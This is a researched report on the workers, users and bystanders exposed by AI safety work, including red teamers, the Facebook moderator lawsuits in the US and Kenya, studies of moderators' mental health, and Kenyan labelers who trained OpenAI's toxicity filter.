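# Who Bears the Risk of Frontier AI Testing and Red Teaming

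## The people exposed by AI safety work and the rules meant to protect them

Safety content work covers three jobs in which people look at harmful material so that others see less of it. Content moderators review what users post and remove whatever breaks the law or a platform's rules. Data labelers tag text, images or model answers, and developers then train a model or filter on the tags. Red teamers attack an AI system, as a hostile user would, to find the harmful things they can make it do. Several research papers, including *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025), call these jobs "responsible AI content work".

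The news site Coda Story described the shifts of a 27-year-old Ethiopian moderator, a former university science teacher it called Wabe, at the outsourcing firm that did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa. Wabe had 60 to 70 seconds to decide whether a photo or video broke Facebook's rules on anything from hate speech to child exploitation, which comes to more than 400 decisions in eight hours without a break.

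A labeler handles one passage or picture at a time. Before a model can learn to write autopsy reports, for instance, people have to sort and annotate thousands of examples, according to *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), an AFP story published in Dawn.

A red teamer tests a model by conversing with it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. The tester takes on a persona, such as a sex trafficker or an online harasser, plans how that person might get past the model's safeguards, and reads the answer to judge how harmful it is. The persona can also be innocent, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. Some testers have to study how a hate group behaves before they can imitate its members.

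People have to look at forbidden material because developers can't write a rule that lets software identify it on its own. A filter learns from examples that people have already sorted into acceptable and unacceptable, and training finds the statistical pattern that separates the two groups. A photograph of a wound may be a medical record or a trophy, and a threat may be a joke between friends, so someone has to look and decide before training. Someone has to look again afterwards, because developers measure a filter's error rate by comparing its decisions with human ones. The need is more direct with a chatbot, because a developer who wants to know whether it will help a harasser has to ask for that help and look at the response.

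Software has taken over part of the job. In constitutional AI, one of the approaches that *Organization Matters* (2025) mentions, developers write a set of principles and a model grades answers against them, which replaces many human labels. Other developers use one model to attack another. People still choose the principles, check samples of the grading and settle the cases where it fails, and Gillespie and colleagues doubt that machines will ever fully take over judgments about such contested and shifting topics. *Locating Risk* (2025) describes how, as software takes over routine labeling, the items left for people are increasingly the sensitive ones. The average hour of work can therefore get worse even if total exposure falls.

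In India alone, about 70,000 people do this kind of reviewing for about 20,000 rupees a month, according to a November 2026 report in the Hindi-language newspaper Dainik Bhaskar on moderators who fall ill from screening child abuse material. The report opens with a woman who had heard that she was keeping children safe and making the world better, and who wanted to know why this had to harm her own mental health. She did not deny that the work protects people, and some who do it are proud of it. *Organization Matters* quotes one red teamer who said that red teams act as security guards for generative AI and another who called the work "very meaningful".

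### Workers, users and bystanders

AI testing exposes users and bystanders to risk, as well as workers. Users are exposed whenever a company runs a deployment pilot, a release partly meant to find out how a system behaves. Research bystanders are people with no part in the test, such as a pedestrian on a street where a company is trying out a driverless car, or a stranger who gets an email from an AI agent on trial. Unlike bystanders, who have agreed to nothing, workers have at least taken a job and users have agreed to use a product, though often without knowing which of its behaviors the company is still unsure of.

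The best evidence concerns workers' mental health. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) reviews research showing that moderators who review child sexual abuse material can develop intrusive thoughts, emotional numbing and other symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), at levels comparable to those of emergency responders. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) compared contractors in several countries and moderators in the United States with technical support staff and data labelers, using data collected between June 2021 and August 2024. The paper acknowledges that support staff are an imperfect comparison because dealing with frustrated customers is also distressing. If that is right, any gap between the groups understates the distress that moderation causes.

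Workers can lose money as well. In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, a freelancer named John says that his earnings had dropped below the national minimum wage and that he once spent two hours preparing for a project that never came. The legal risk lies mostly in non-disclosure agreements, which forbid workers to talk about the job. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found that these agreements threaten harsh penalties for anyone who speaks out. Physical harm is less obvious in a desk job, though Gillespie and colleagues note that long exposure may raise the risk of illness and substance abuse.

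Users and bystanders face a different mix of harms. A user who follows a chatbot's bad medical advice can be injured, and one who follows its bad financial advice can lose their savings. A bystander may have private details published or, as in the case of the driverless car, may die. People in both groups usually experience a single failure rather than a stream of disturbing material, and they usually have no warning and nobody on hand whose job is to help.

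### From war games to chatbots

Red teaming began as a way to test plans. According to Gillespie and colleagues, the US military coined the term for exercises in which some of its own forces played the enemy. Red stood for the Soviet Union, the enemy during the Cold War. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the use of red for the enemy further back, to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces represented Prussia and red pieces its opponent.

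Red teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US National Security Agency used red teams to probe classified systems. Companies later hired "tiger teams" for similar work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) distinguishes red teaming from penetration testing, in which experts look for holes in a system, because a red team starts with a particular adversary and maps what that adversary could exploit. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) recommended red teaming for AI-assisted hacking and for adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that fool a model. But Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term unless they had worked in the military or cybersecurity. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 volunteers attacked chatbots at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In October 2023, President Biden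 signed an executive order, since rescinded, that required developers of the riskiest models to share their red-team results with the government.

When red teaming moved from security to AI, successful attacks began to expose testers to abusive material. A red teamer who gets past a chatbot's safeguards has to read and grade the abuse he or she asked for, whereas a tester who gets into a server room only has to report an unlocked door.

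### The parallel with content moderation

Gillespie and colleagues argue that red teaming is repeating the early history of content moderation. Social media companies realized they needed moderators only when users and reporters complained about what was appearing on their services. At first they gave the job to their own engineers, who worked by instinct; the early rule was "Feel bad? Take it down". Later they passed it to contractors, many of them overseas, used non-disclosure agreements to keep them quiet, and were slow to provide psychological support.

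AI companies began from similar complaints and listed very similar dangers: graphic violence, hate speech, sexual content, terrorism, self-harm and child abuse. Their labor practices are becoming similar too. Anthropic enlisted several hundred crowdworkers, people who take paid tasks through an online platform, and told them to "make the AI behave badly". OpenAI sought help from more than 50 outside experts before it released GPT-4, and Gillespie and colleagues observe that companies tend to compensate such experts with prestige, job prospects or free use of the model. The testers at DEF CON were volunteers.

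The essay draws on its four authors' earlier studies and on published accounts. All four work at Microsoft, which runs its own red teams, though they say they used no internal information. The analogy it makes is easy to document for labor arrangements but still largely a forecast for health. *I've Seen Enough* says only that a similar pattern of risk "could emerge" in red teaming, and *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* notes how little psychological research on red teamers exists.

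The people who run red teaming have learned part of the lesson from content moderation. Anthropic consulted trust-and-safety specialists on how to protect its crowdworkers, and DEF CON had therapists on call. Nobody visited the therapists, which the organizers took as a sign that the event was safe, but Gillespie and colleagues reply that people may need help and not ask for it. Unlike moderators, who judge what somebody else made, red teamers have to imagine the cruelty first, which adds the possibility of moral injury, a lasting guilt over acts that violate one's own beliefs.

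### Three bodies of rules

Societies already have rules to protect people whose work or participation puts them in danger. Occupational safety law requires employers to reduce hazards. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health ranks the ways to do this from most to least effective in CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls*. A print shop that uses solvent-based ink is a simple example, and it can be compared with a moderator's queue.

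| Level | Print shop | Moderator's queue |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate | Drop the process that needs solvent | Block known abuse images automatically, so that nobody views them again |
| Substitute | Switch to plant-based ink | Give the moderator a written summary in place of the video |
| Engineer | Ventilate the room | Blur, gray out and mute everything by default |
| Organize | Rotate staff and add breaks | Rotate staff and cap the hours on the worst categories |
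| Protect the individual | Hand out respirators | Provide counseling |

The upper levels of the hierarchy of controls rank higher because they control exposure without relying much on workers' actions. Lower down, protection takes constant effort from workers and supervisors, and CDC advises employers not to rely on personal equipment alone where better controls exist. Most of what companies offer red teamers belongs at the bottom. Gillespie and colleagues list content warnings, opt-outs, breaks, mood checks and a choice of topics, all of which try to manage the worker without removing the hazard. Part of the reason is that red teamers have to find harmful outputs, so some exposure comes with the job. Automated attacks come closest to elimination, the top level of the hierarchy.

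Research ethics starts from consent. Its main American text is the Belmont Report of 1979, which the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces as *Read the Belmont Report*. A national commission wrote it after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left poor Black men without effective treatment for syphilis in order to watch the disease run its course. The commission set out three principles, and HHS still bases its rules for research on human subjects on them:

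- Respect for persons requires informed consent. People must receive the relevant information, understand it and agree freely, without threats and without a reward so large that it clouds their judgment. They must also be able to withdraw.
- Beneficence requires researchers to minimize possible harms, maximize possible benefits and show that the benefits justify the risks.
- Justice requires a fair choice of subjects. Researchers may not keep turning to the poor or the powerless because they are easy to reach.

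An ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, applies these principles. This committee must approve a study before it starts. Its members read the plan and ask whether the study needs human subjects, whether the researchers could lower the risks, and what they will tell participants. US law requires this review for only some of the tests that companies run.

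The justice principle applies directly to safety content work. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that Kenyans still supply underpaid labor for AI training and moderation, while users everywhere benefit from less toxic chatbots. The commission's framework covers bystanders less well. The commission wanted reviewers to weigh risks to families and society at large, but researchers seek consent only from their subjects. In a footnote, it also declined to make policy on "social experimentation", a term that fairly describes some product launches.

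Injury law compensates people after they have been harmed. Workers' compensation is insurance that pays injured employees regardless of who was at fault. A lawsuit is slower and less certain, because the claimant generally has to prove that someone owed them a duty of care and caused the harm by breaching it. Trevin Brownie, a South African whose first video as a Facebook moderator in Nairobi showed a suicide with a small child in the room, told eNCA that he went on to watch hundreds of violent or hateful videos a day for three years. He and more than 180 former colleagues then sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, but even if they win, compensation cannot undo their exposure to this material.

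A person who tests AI models can fall outside workplace safety rules, research ethics review and workers' compensation. Suppose an AI company posts a task on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. The woman who accepts it has to provoke a chatbot into describing torture, and she cannot sleep for weeks afterwards. Under Mechanical Turk's *Participation Agreement*, she is an employee of neither Amazon nor the company that posted the task, so neither accepts an employer's duty to reduce the hazard. The agreement also rules out workers' compensation. If the company treats the task as product testing and the woman as a supplier of data, no ethics board reviews the plan. She could still sue, and a court might look past the wording of the contract, but she would have to show that this one task, which paid perhaps a few dollars, made her ill.

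Governments have noticed people in her position. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the UN's labor agency, adopted a treaty on gig work that Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls a major step. The International Transport Workers' Federation's *Historic victory for platform workers* describes it as the first binding international standard for platform work. The treaty will bind only states that ratify it.

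### Five questions for every case

Because the rules leave such gaps, each case of harm from AI testing has to be examined on its facts, and five questions cover most of them. The first is who faced the danger, because which rules could apply depends largely on whether that person was an employee, a crowdworker, a user or a bystander.

AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* reports that recruiters in Kenya promoted moderation as one of the "jobs of the future" and a stepping stone to a career in AI.

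Salaried red teamers have more job security than contractors, but Gillespie and colleagues suspect that even they may be unable to refuse a request. Complaining also carries risks. AFP reported that GlobalLogic, a subcontractor that helps train Google's Gemini models, dismissed almost 250 people in a single month after several had complained about unequal pay.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) reported that TikTok moderators earned $10 a day. One of them, a Colombian student, worked through the night and saw some of the videos again in his dreams.

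GIZ (2026), the German development agency, found that companies use subcontracting to push risk onto others, which leaves many data workers outside national labor law. Companies can also move the work to another country. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that after moderators brought their lawsuits in Kenya, Meta moved the work to Ghana, where conditions were worse.

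## Facebook's content moderators in the United States and Kenya

Moderators in the United States and Kenya have sued Facebook over harm to their mental health. In the United States, the company agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million. In Kenya, the first case began in May 2022, and the courts have still not decided whether the company, now called Meta, owes its moderators anything. The claimants in both countries worked for contractors, so the lawsuits also raise the question of whether a company is liable for injuries to moderators it does not directly employ.

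### The American settlement

Selena Scola spent nine months moderating Facebook posts that, according to Gizmodo, included scenes of rape, suicide and murder. In September 2018 she sued Facebook in San Mateo County, California, alleging that it had failed to provide a safe workplace and that the job had given her PTSD. Her lawyers said that a loud noise, a cold building or the touch of a computer mouse could trigger her symptoms (Alabama Public Radio, 2020).

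Scola v. Facebook became a class action on behalf of people who had moderated for Facebook's contractors in California, Arizona, Texas or Florida since 2015. Facebook agreed in May 2020 to settle for $52 million. Press reports at the time, such as The Daily Beast's *Facebook Agrees to Pay $52 Million in Settlement With Moderators*, put the class at 11,250 people, or an average of about $4,600 each before legal fees. By the time the court gave final approval in July 2021, the moderators' lawyers counted more than 14,000 people, according to PR Newswire's *Facebook To Pay $52 Million To Class Of Content Moderators* (2021). That lowers the average to about $3,700, also before fees.

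Each class member was due at least $1,000 from the fund, and could spend it on a medical screening or keep it. Anyone who wanted more had to submit proof of a diagnosis by March 14, 2022, Top Class Actions reported. A qualifying diagnosis brought a further payment for treatment and could also bring damages of up to $50,000, depending on how much money remained after the screening and treatment payments.

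Paying each of the 14,000 moderators a flat $1,000 would use $14 million, leaving $38 million before fees, enough for only 760 awards of $50,000. The moderators' lawyers expected about half the class to qualify for more than the flat payment, according to Law & Crime. If half did, there would be about $5,400 for each of them, before fees, to cover both treatment and damages. Some of the moderators earned $28,800 a year, so the flat payment was less than two weeks' wages for them.

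Facebook also promised to require its contractors to provide coaching sessions with licensed mental health counselors and to improve the review software. The Star-Advertiser's *Scarred Facebook moderators to get $52M for mental health* describes tools that gave moderators more control over how they viewed an image. Such tools rank well above counseling in the hierarchy of controls. The promises covered all moderation operations for Facebook in the United States but none elsewhere.

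### The suits in Nairobi

Facebook had meanwhile opened a moderation hub in Kenya. In early 2019 it hired Samasource, now called Sama, to review posts from sub-Saharan Africa, as Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues recount in *Beyond Content Exposure* (2026). Sama, a San Francisco company with a large office in Nairobi, recruited moderators from across Africa and moved them to Kenya. It later labeled text for OpenAI.

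Daniel Motaung, a South African who had just left university and wanted to support his family, was one of the first. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta & Sama lawsuit (re poor working conditions & human trafficking, Kenya)* summarizes the court filings, which claim that Sama's adverts used terms such as "call centre agents" and did not warn of disturbing content. Motaung was later diagnosed with PTSD, severe depression and anxiety, and his epilepsy returned. Sama fired him soon after he tried to form a union.

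He sued both companies in Nairobi's employment court on May 10, 2022. His lawyers argue that misleading adverts amounted to forced labor, and that bringing disadvantaged people to Nairobi under false pretenses amounted to human trafficking. He wants compensation for current and former Sama staff. He also wants the court to order that outsourced moderators get the same health care and pay scale as Meta's own employees, that unions be protected, and that the Nairobi office undergo an independent human rights audit.

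Sama calls the allegations "both inaccurate and disappointing" and says it fired Motaung for bullying and coercing colleagues. Meta's lawyers replied that the company "was not and has never been his employer" and that a Kenyan court could not try a company that was not registered in Kenya.

The claim about the adverts has some independent support. Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed 15 people who had moderated for Meta or TikTok in Africa, and many described job adverts for "customer service" or "translation". A former TikTok moderator from Nigeria learned what the job was on the first day of training. Another said the training videos contained no violence. By then many recruits had moved to another country and could not easily afford to go home. Some also worked on expired permits that only their employer could renew, which made it even harder to refuse the work.

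In 2023 Sama laid off all 260 moderators at the Nairobi hub. Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports the moderators' cases, says this was punishment for complaining about pay and conditions. A group of 185 former moderators, including Trevin Brownie, sued Meta and Sama over the dismissals and the damage to their health.

Meta then tried to have the claims against it in both cases dismissed. In February 2023 the employment court refused to dismiss Motaung's suit against it. In June, according to a TechReport story listed by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Meta was "considered primary employer" of the moderators. In September 2024 the court of appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in both suits, which meant Kenyan courts could hear the claims but did not decide whether they were true. Motaung is still waiting for a trial because the employment court postponed a ruling in February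 2026. The group's case is also undecided.

A claim for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, about $28 million, became public in 2026. Two articles in The Standard differ on how many moderators are bringing it. Muthoni, in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, puts the number at 30, while Odongo (2026), in *The human cost of keeping social media clean*, puts it at almost 190. The claim would be worth about $930,000 per person with 30 claimants and under $150,000 with 190. Odongo worked from the court records of 30 former workers, so it is possible that 30 people gave evidence in a claim on behalf of many more. The claim was still pending in September 2026.

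According to those records, the time allowed for each item fell from 70 seconds to 50, which raises the load to about 575 decisions in an eight-hour shift without breaks. Moderators received medical cover of around 50,000 shillings, or less than $400. Their non-disclosure agreements were so broad that many felt unable to tell a therapist what was causing their symptoms. Sama did not answer the newspaper's questions.

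### What the diagnoses can show

The strongest evidence in the Nairobi cases comes from Ian Kanyanya, the head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He assessed 144 of the 185 claimants, and their lawyers filed his reports on December 4, 2024. *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024) reports that he classed 81 percent of those he assessed as having "severe" PTSD. That is about 117 people. Some newspapers reported that more than 140 had severe PTSD, apparently because they counted everyone he diagnosed as a severe case. Foxglove went further, saying that "hundreds" of moderators had been tested.

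A court deciding damages needs this kind of evidence because it concerns the claimants themselves and comes from a senior clinician. Some symptoms were also tied to specific content, which makes them hard to blame on a previous job or an unhappy marriage. One woman developed a fear of dotted patterns after she saw maggots crawling out of a decomposing hand, and others had nightmares about images they had reviewed. Odongo adds that the symptoms had lasted for at least a year after the moderators left, so they were unlikely to be a passing reaction to a bad job. Kanyanya concluded that moderating Facebook was the primary cause.

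The reports cover only claimants who volunteered to be assessed, so they cannot give the rate of PTSD among moderators in general. If none of the 41 claimants who were not assessed had severe PTSD, the share drops to 63 percent of all claimants. Moderators who are well also have less reason to join such a lawsuit. Diagnosing PTSD depends heavily on what patients say about themselves, and these patients stood to gain from a serious diagnosis. That is no evidence that anyone exaggerated, but it is a reason to look for a second source.

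The reports also cannot separate the effect of the images from the effects of everything else that happened to these people. Nobody had examined the moderators before they started. Some came from countries at war, many were far from home, and all had lost their jobs. Kanyanya had no comparison group of workers who had also moved to Nairobi for an outsourcing firm and been dismissed, but who had labeled harmless pictures.

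Surveys of moderators elsewhere supply some of the missing data. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) found that only a few recent studies had tried to measure moderators' well-being, with little agreement on what to measure. The best known are by Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University in London. They used the CORE-10, which asks ten questions about the past week. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and a higher total means more distress. The usual cutoff for distress resembling that of patients is 11, and a score of 13 or more is associated with clinical depression.

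The first survey, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (2024), recruited moderators through a link posted on social media and asked them to pass it on. Of the 213 people who began, 188 completed the CORE-10. Later writers quote very different results from the survey because it reports several cut-offs: 53 percent scored above 11, 47.6 percent scored 13 or more, and 34.6 percent were in the "moderate-to-severe" range. Anyone with the link could take part, and *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) acknowledges that traumatized people may have been more willing to respond and that some respondents may never have been moderators.

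Spence and DeMarco therefore repeated the survey inside a single company that moderates for the entertainment industry. Of its roughly 200 moderators, 160 replied, so self-selection can explain much less of the result. Distress was lower, with 24.4 percent in the moderate-to-severe range and 33.75 percent scoring 13 or more. The 24.4 percent figure comes from the body of the paper, but the abstract gives it as "over a quarter". The work was also lighter than Facebook's. Fewer than three in ten moderators saw something distressing every day, and the most common answer was less than once a month. The company's staff sent out the survey link, and the company does not allow the data to be shared.

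In both surveys, people who saw distressing material daily reported more distress than those who rarely saw it. But in the first survey, this link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers accounted for supportive colleagues, feedback on the value of the work and guilt about taking breaks. Because participants in each survey answered only once, the results cannot show whether supportive colleagues protect moderators or whether distressed moderators withdraw from their colleagues.

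Abdelkadir and colleagues gave the same questionnaire to 134 moderators in Africa, 49 of whom had worked for Meta's contractors. The average score was 21.9, about double the 10.7 at the entertainment company Spence and DeMarco studied. The former Meta moderators averaged 25.9, and 38 of the 49 scored in the top two bands, which start at around 20. Spence and DeMarco's "moderate-to-severe" group is broader, including everyone above the mild range, so the real gap is wider than the percentages suggest. For the general population, Spence and DeMarco cite an average of 4.7, while Abdelkadir and colleagues cite 9.9. The African moderators scored far above both averages, but the entertainment company's moderators scored only slightly above the higher one.

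This survey is not fully independent of the lawsuits. The researchers recruited through online groups of moderators, their team included former moderators, and some of the 49 may well be among the 185 claimants. They excluded current Meta moderators to avoid exposing them to scrutiny at work. This matters because, among TikTok moderators, those who had left the job were more distressed than those who had stayed, with average scores of 21.1 and 17.2. After adjusting for such differences, the researchers found no significant difference between Meta and TikTok moderators. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not, so unemployment may account for part of the harm, although illness can also keep people out of work.

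*I've Seen Enough* is the only one of these studies with clinical interviews and a comparison group. On a questionnaire, 5 of its 19 American moderators scored above the cut-off for PTSD. When trained interviewers examined them, only 1 met the full criteria, compared with none of the 26 data labelers and support staff in the comparison group. Three moderators had a current mood disorder, such as depression, and no one in the comparison group did. The paper states that it cannot prove the job was the cause, since it too has no measurements from before people started work.

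| People examined | Method | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 of 185 claimants in Nairobi | Assessment by a hospital clinician | 81% with severe PTSD | All were suing, and there was no comparison group |
| 188 moderators, Europeans the largest group | Open online questionnaire | 34.6% with moderate-to-severe distress | Anyone could answer |
| 160 of about 200 moderators at one entertainment company | Questionnaire sent out by the company | 24.4% with moderate-to-severe distress | Lighter material than Facebook's |
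| 49 former Meta moderators in Africa | Questionnaire sent to moderators' groups | 78% in the top two bands for distress | Possible overlap with the claimants |
| 19 American moderators and 26 other tech workers | Clinical interviews | PTSD in 1 moderator and none of the others | Very small sample |

The gap between one in 19 and four in five is too large for lawsuits alone to explain. The American moderators were in a much better position. More than half earned at least $90,000 a year, two in five were direct employees of a large technology company, and they spent under five hours a day on distressing material. A moderator in Nairobi earned about $2.20 an hour, according to the court records, and was not allowed to skip items for being too graphic. So it is quite possible that both results are roughly right for the people examined, and that how a company organizes the work has a lot to do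 with how many of its moderators fall ill.

### Who owes the duty of care

Outsourcing divides control over that work between two companies. Meta writes the content rules and supplies the review software. Sama recruited, employed and paid the moderators and hired the counselors. An employer's duty of care usually comes with the employment contract, so an injured moderator has a claim against Sama, the smaller company, but on the face of it none against Meta, even though the job was to apply Meta's rules to posts on its platform. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* cites a report that a platform can pay one contractor as much as $500 million a year.

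Motaung's lawyers try to close this gap by arguing that Sama was Meta's agent. They say Sama's moderators worked in Facebook's internal systems and alongside its staff, and that Meta's software recorded the moderators' screen time and movements during working hours. In their view, Meta should have an employer's duties if it controlled the work as an employer would.

Meta's own defense partly supports that argument. The company told CNN that its contracts with outsourcing firms set out expectations about counseling, training and fair pay. In the Scola settlement, it also agreed to require its American contractors to provide licensed counselors. A company that can write such terms into a contract has power over the working conditions of people it does not employ. The counterargument is that customers often set standards for suppliers without becoming the employer of their staff. If courts treated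 a clause about counseling as proof of control, cautious companies might leave it out.

There is reason to doubt that moderators receive what the contracts require. All 15 people whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed found their employer's wellness program unhelpful, and they said that managers learned what was said to counselors in private. A TikTok moderator calculated that the two therapists on a shift could see at most 42 of more than 200 people a day. When clients visited, managers chose quiet employees to speak to them, and one client's representative was escorted even to the toilet. Pauline, a former Facebook moderator who had gone home to South Africa, was left with the number of a Kenyan helpline she could not afford to call.

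Counseling can help in some workplaces. At the company Spence and DeMarco studied, 40 percent of moderators thought the service had improved their mental health, and those who used it had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, the distress caused by exposure to other people's suffering. But it made no significant difference to their general distress, and moderators who worried about confidentiality did worse on every measure.

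Meta also points out that moderators can blur graphic images or view them in black and white. Zeyneb, a former TikTok moderator, explained that when a similar tool grays out part of an image, moderators miss violations and their accuracy scores fall. These tools protect moderators only if the employer accepts slower or less accurate work from those who use them.

No American court decided whether Facebook owed a duty of care to its contractors' staff, because the company settled first. Kenyan courts have gone further and held that Meta must answer the claims, but they have not yet ruled on them. Spence and DeMarco report that a Spanish court found a moderator's mental illness to be work-related. That ruling addresses causation, the hardest part of most such claims, but does not by itself make the platform responsible.

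Kenya's politics may matter as much as its courts. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya’s High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, argues that the government wants outsourcing jobs so badly that it has in effect taken Meta's side. Her article concerns a separate suit over Facebook posts that preceded the murder of an Ethiopian professor, but the government has the same interest in the moderators' cases. Ngugi (2026), in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, reports that the Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, wants compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. The group objects that workers now have to seek redress from a contractor while another company benefits from their work.

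### Training the replacement

In Europe, the dispute has shifted to the purpose of moderators' decisions. Each decision to remove a post or leave it up can also be used to train a filter. *Facebook und Tiktok* (2026), an article on the Swiss news site Infosperber, describes the two platforms' moderators as sacrificed to train AI. According to the article, they looked at the worst of social media for years without being told why.

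The largest documented job loss was in Barcelona, where the Canadian firm Telus had moderated content for Meta since 2018 in languages including Spanish, French and Hebrew. Meta ended the contract, and in 2025 Telus laid off 2,062 people under a package agreed with the main unions. The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026) reports that a smaller union, FIST, has asked a court to cancel the layoffs and order the two companies to rehire the workers.

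FIST calls the layoffs retaliation. More than half of those dismissed had begun legal action over wages that varied with the language they worked in, and some had sued over the psychological toll. Lawyers for Meta and Telus told the court that the reasons were economic. Meta's lawyer called the company's relationship with the Telus subsidiary "purely commercial", much the same defense as in Nairobi. In the newspaper's account, neither side mentioned AI. The evidence from the hearing does not establish that software replaced these moderators, though software may have made it easier for Meta to do without them.

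Many moderators would welcome automation of the worst material. Jelani, a former Facebook moderator in Kenya, told Abdelkadir and colleagues that some items "should not be handled by human beings at all". Better filters would spare future moderators from seeing such material. But the moderators whose decisions make those filters possible have already seen the images, and they may lose both their income and their employer's counseling when the filters work. People deciding whether to take the job would want to know that. The court in Barcelona heard FIST's case in September 2026 and did not say when it would rule.

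## The Kenyan workers who labelled toxic text for OpenAI

While some of Sama's employees in Nairobi moderated Facebook, about three dozen others labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI. They started in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, describes their work. GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was trained on hundreds of billions of words of internet text and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Removing the abuse from that text by hand would have taken hundreds of people decades. OpenAI wanted a filter that could do it, and Sama's workers labeled examples to train that filter.

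### How a toxicity filter learns

OpenAI researchers published a method for building such a filter in August 2022, five months after Sama delivered its last labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) first defines what the filter should catch, using five broad categories (sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment) and dividing some of them by severity. For example, it treats sex education as acceptable and erotica as undesired, and it places sexual content involving minors in the most severe grade. It rates calling an ethnic group dishonest as less severe than calling for its members to be killed.

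Labelers then apply these definitions to real passages, and OpenAI's auditors check some of their answers. When labelers and auditors disagree, they discuss the case and the researchers rewrite the instructions. In March 2022, one of Sama's labelers was reading a story in which a rape victim later seems to consent, and she asked OpenAI whether it counted as sexual violence. Perrigo found no reply in the document.

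In training, the model estimates the probability that a passage belongs to each of eight categories, which are the five broad ones plus the most severe grades of sexual content, hate and violence. If it gives a probability of 0.2 for violence to a passage that a labeler marked as violent, the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its next estimate for such a passage is a little higher. After many thousands of these corrections, the model can score text that nobody has labeled.

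Before OpenAI trains a chatbot, it can run the filter over the training text and discard whatever scores above a chosen threshold, so that the chatbot learns less from abuse. Once the chatbot is in use, the filter can check each answer before the user sees it. A lower threshold catches more abuse but also blocks more innocent text, such as advice for rape survivors. OpenAI confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's work helped it clean up training data and build a detection tool that it later added to ChatGPT.

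The worst passages are useful because a filter needs examples of each grade of severity to learn to tell them apart, and severe examples are rare. In a sample of prompts from OpenAI's users, Markov and colleagues found hateful threats in 0.017 percent, or about one in 5,900. Someone reading prompts at random would have to read almost 6 million to find 1,000 threats.

Rarity also makes errors hard to spot. A labeler who never marked anything as a threat would be right 99.98 percent of the time. The researchers therefore audit each category using ten passages that labelers marked as undesired and ten that the model rates as probably undesired. They score the labelers with F1, which combines precision (P), the share of their flags that were correct, with recall (R), the share of real cases they caught: F1 = 2PR / (P + R). A labeler who flags nothing has a recall of zero and gets no credit for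 leaving harmless passages unflagged.

To find more of the rare cases, the researchers used the current version of the filter to select much of what people labeled next. Some passages were still chosen at random, but others had high scores for abuse or scores near 0.5, where the model was least certain. This method, called active learning, found up to 22 times as many undesired passages as random selection. It saves the developer money but gives labelers more of the material most likely to disturb them.

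The researchers also had GPT-3 write artificial examples, including forum posts about self-harm. These helped with the rarest categories, but people still had to label and check them. When the researchers added a much larger batch of artificial text without such careful labelling, the filter got worse.

### Seventy passages a day, or 250

Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips, and interviewed four of the labelers, who stayed anonymous because they feared for their livelihoods. OpenAI had signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total. Sama divided the labelers into three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence.

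Three of the labelers said that Sama expected them to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said the number was 70. The passages ranged from about 100 words to well over 1,000. The labelers' figures work out to two to four minutes per passage, and Sama's to almost eight.

The value of the contracts gives a rough check on these rates. OpenAI said they came to about $150,000 in the end, because Sama canceled them early. At the contract rate of $12.50 an hour, that pays for 12,000 hours, or about 1,300 nine-hour shifts. In that time, labelers would have read about 93,000 passages at Sama's rate, or 200,000 to 333,000 at the rate they described. Perrigo reported that OpenAI sent "tens of thousands", which fits Sama's number better. But developers often have several people label the same passage to see whether they agree, and if OpenAI did so here, the higher numbers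 are plausible too. The labelers' rate was also a target, which they may not always have met.

All four said the work had left them mentally scarred. One had recurring visions after reading a graphic account of bestiality that took place in front of a child, and said that by Friday he was "disturbed from thinking through that picture". Sama offered "wellness" sessions, but the labelers said these were unhelpful and were rare because of the pressure to be productive. Two said they could attend only group sessions, and one said managers repeatedly turned down requests for individual counseling. Sama said this was incorrect and that licensed therapists were available at any time, individually or in groups. Workers who are suing Sama and Meta later described much the same dispute to CBS News.

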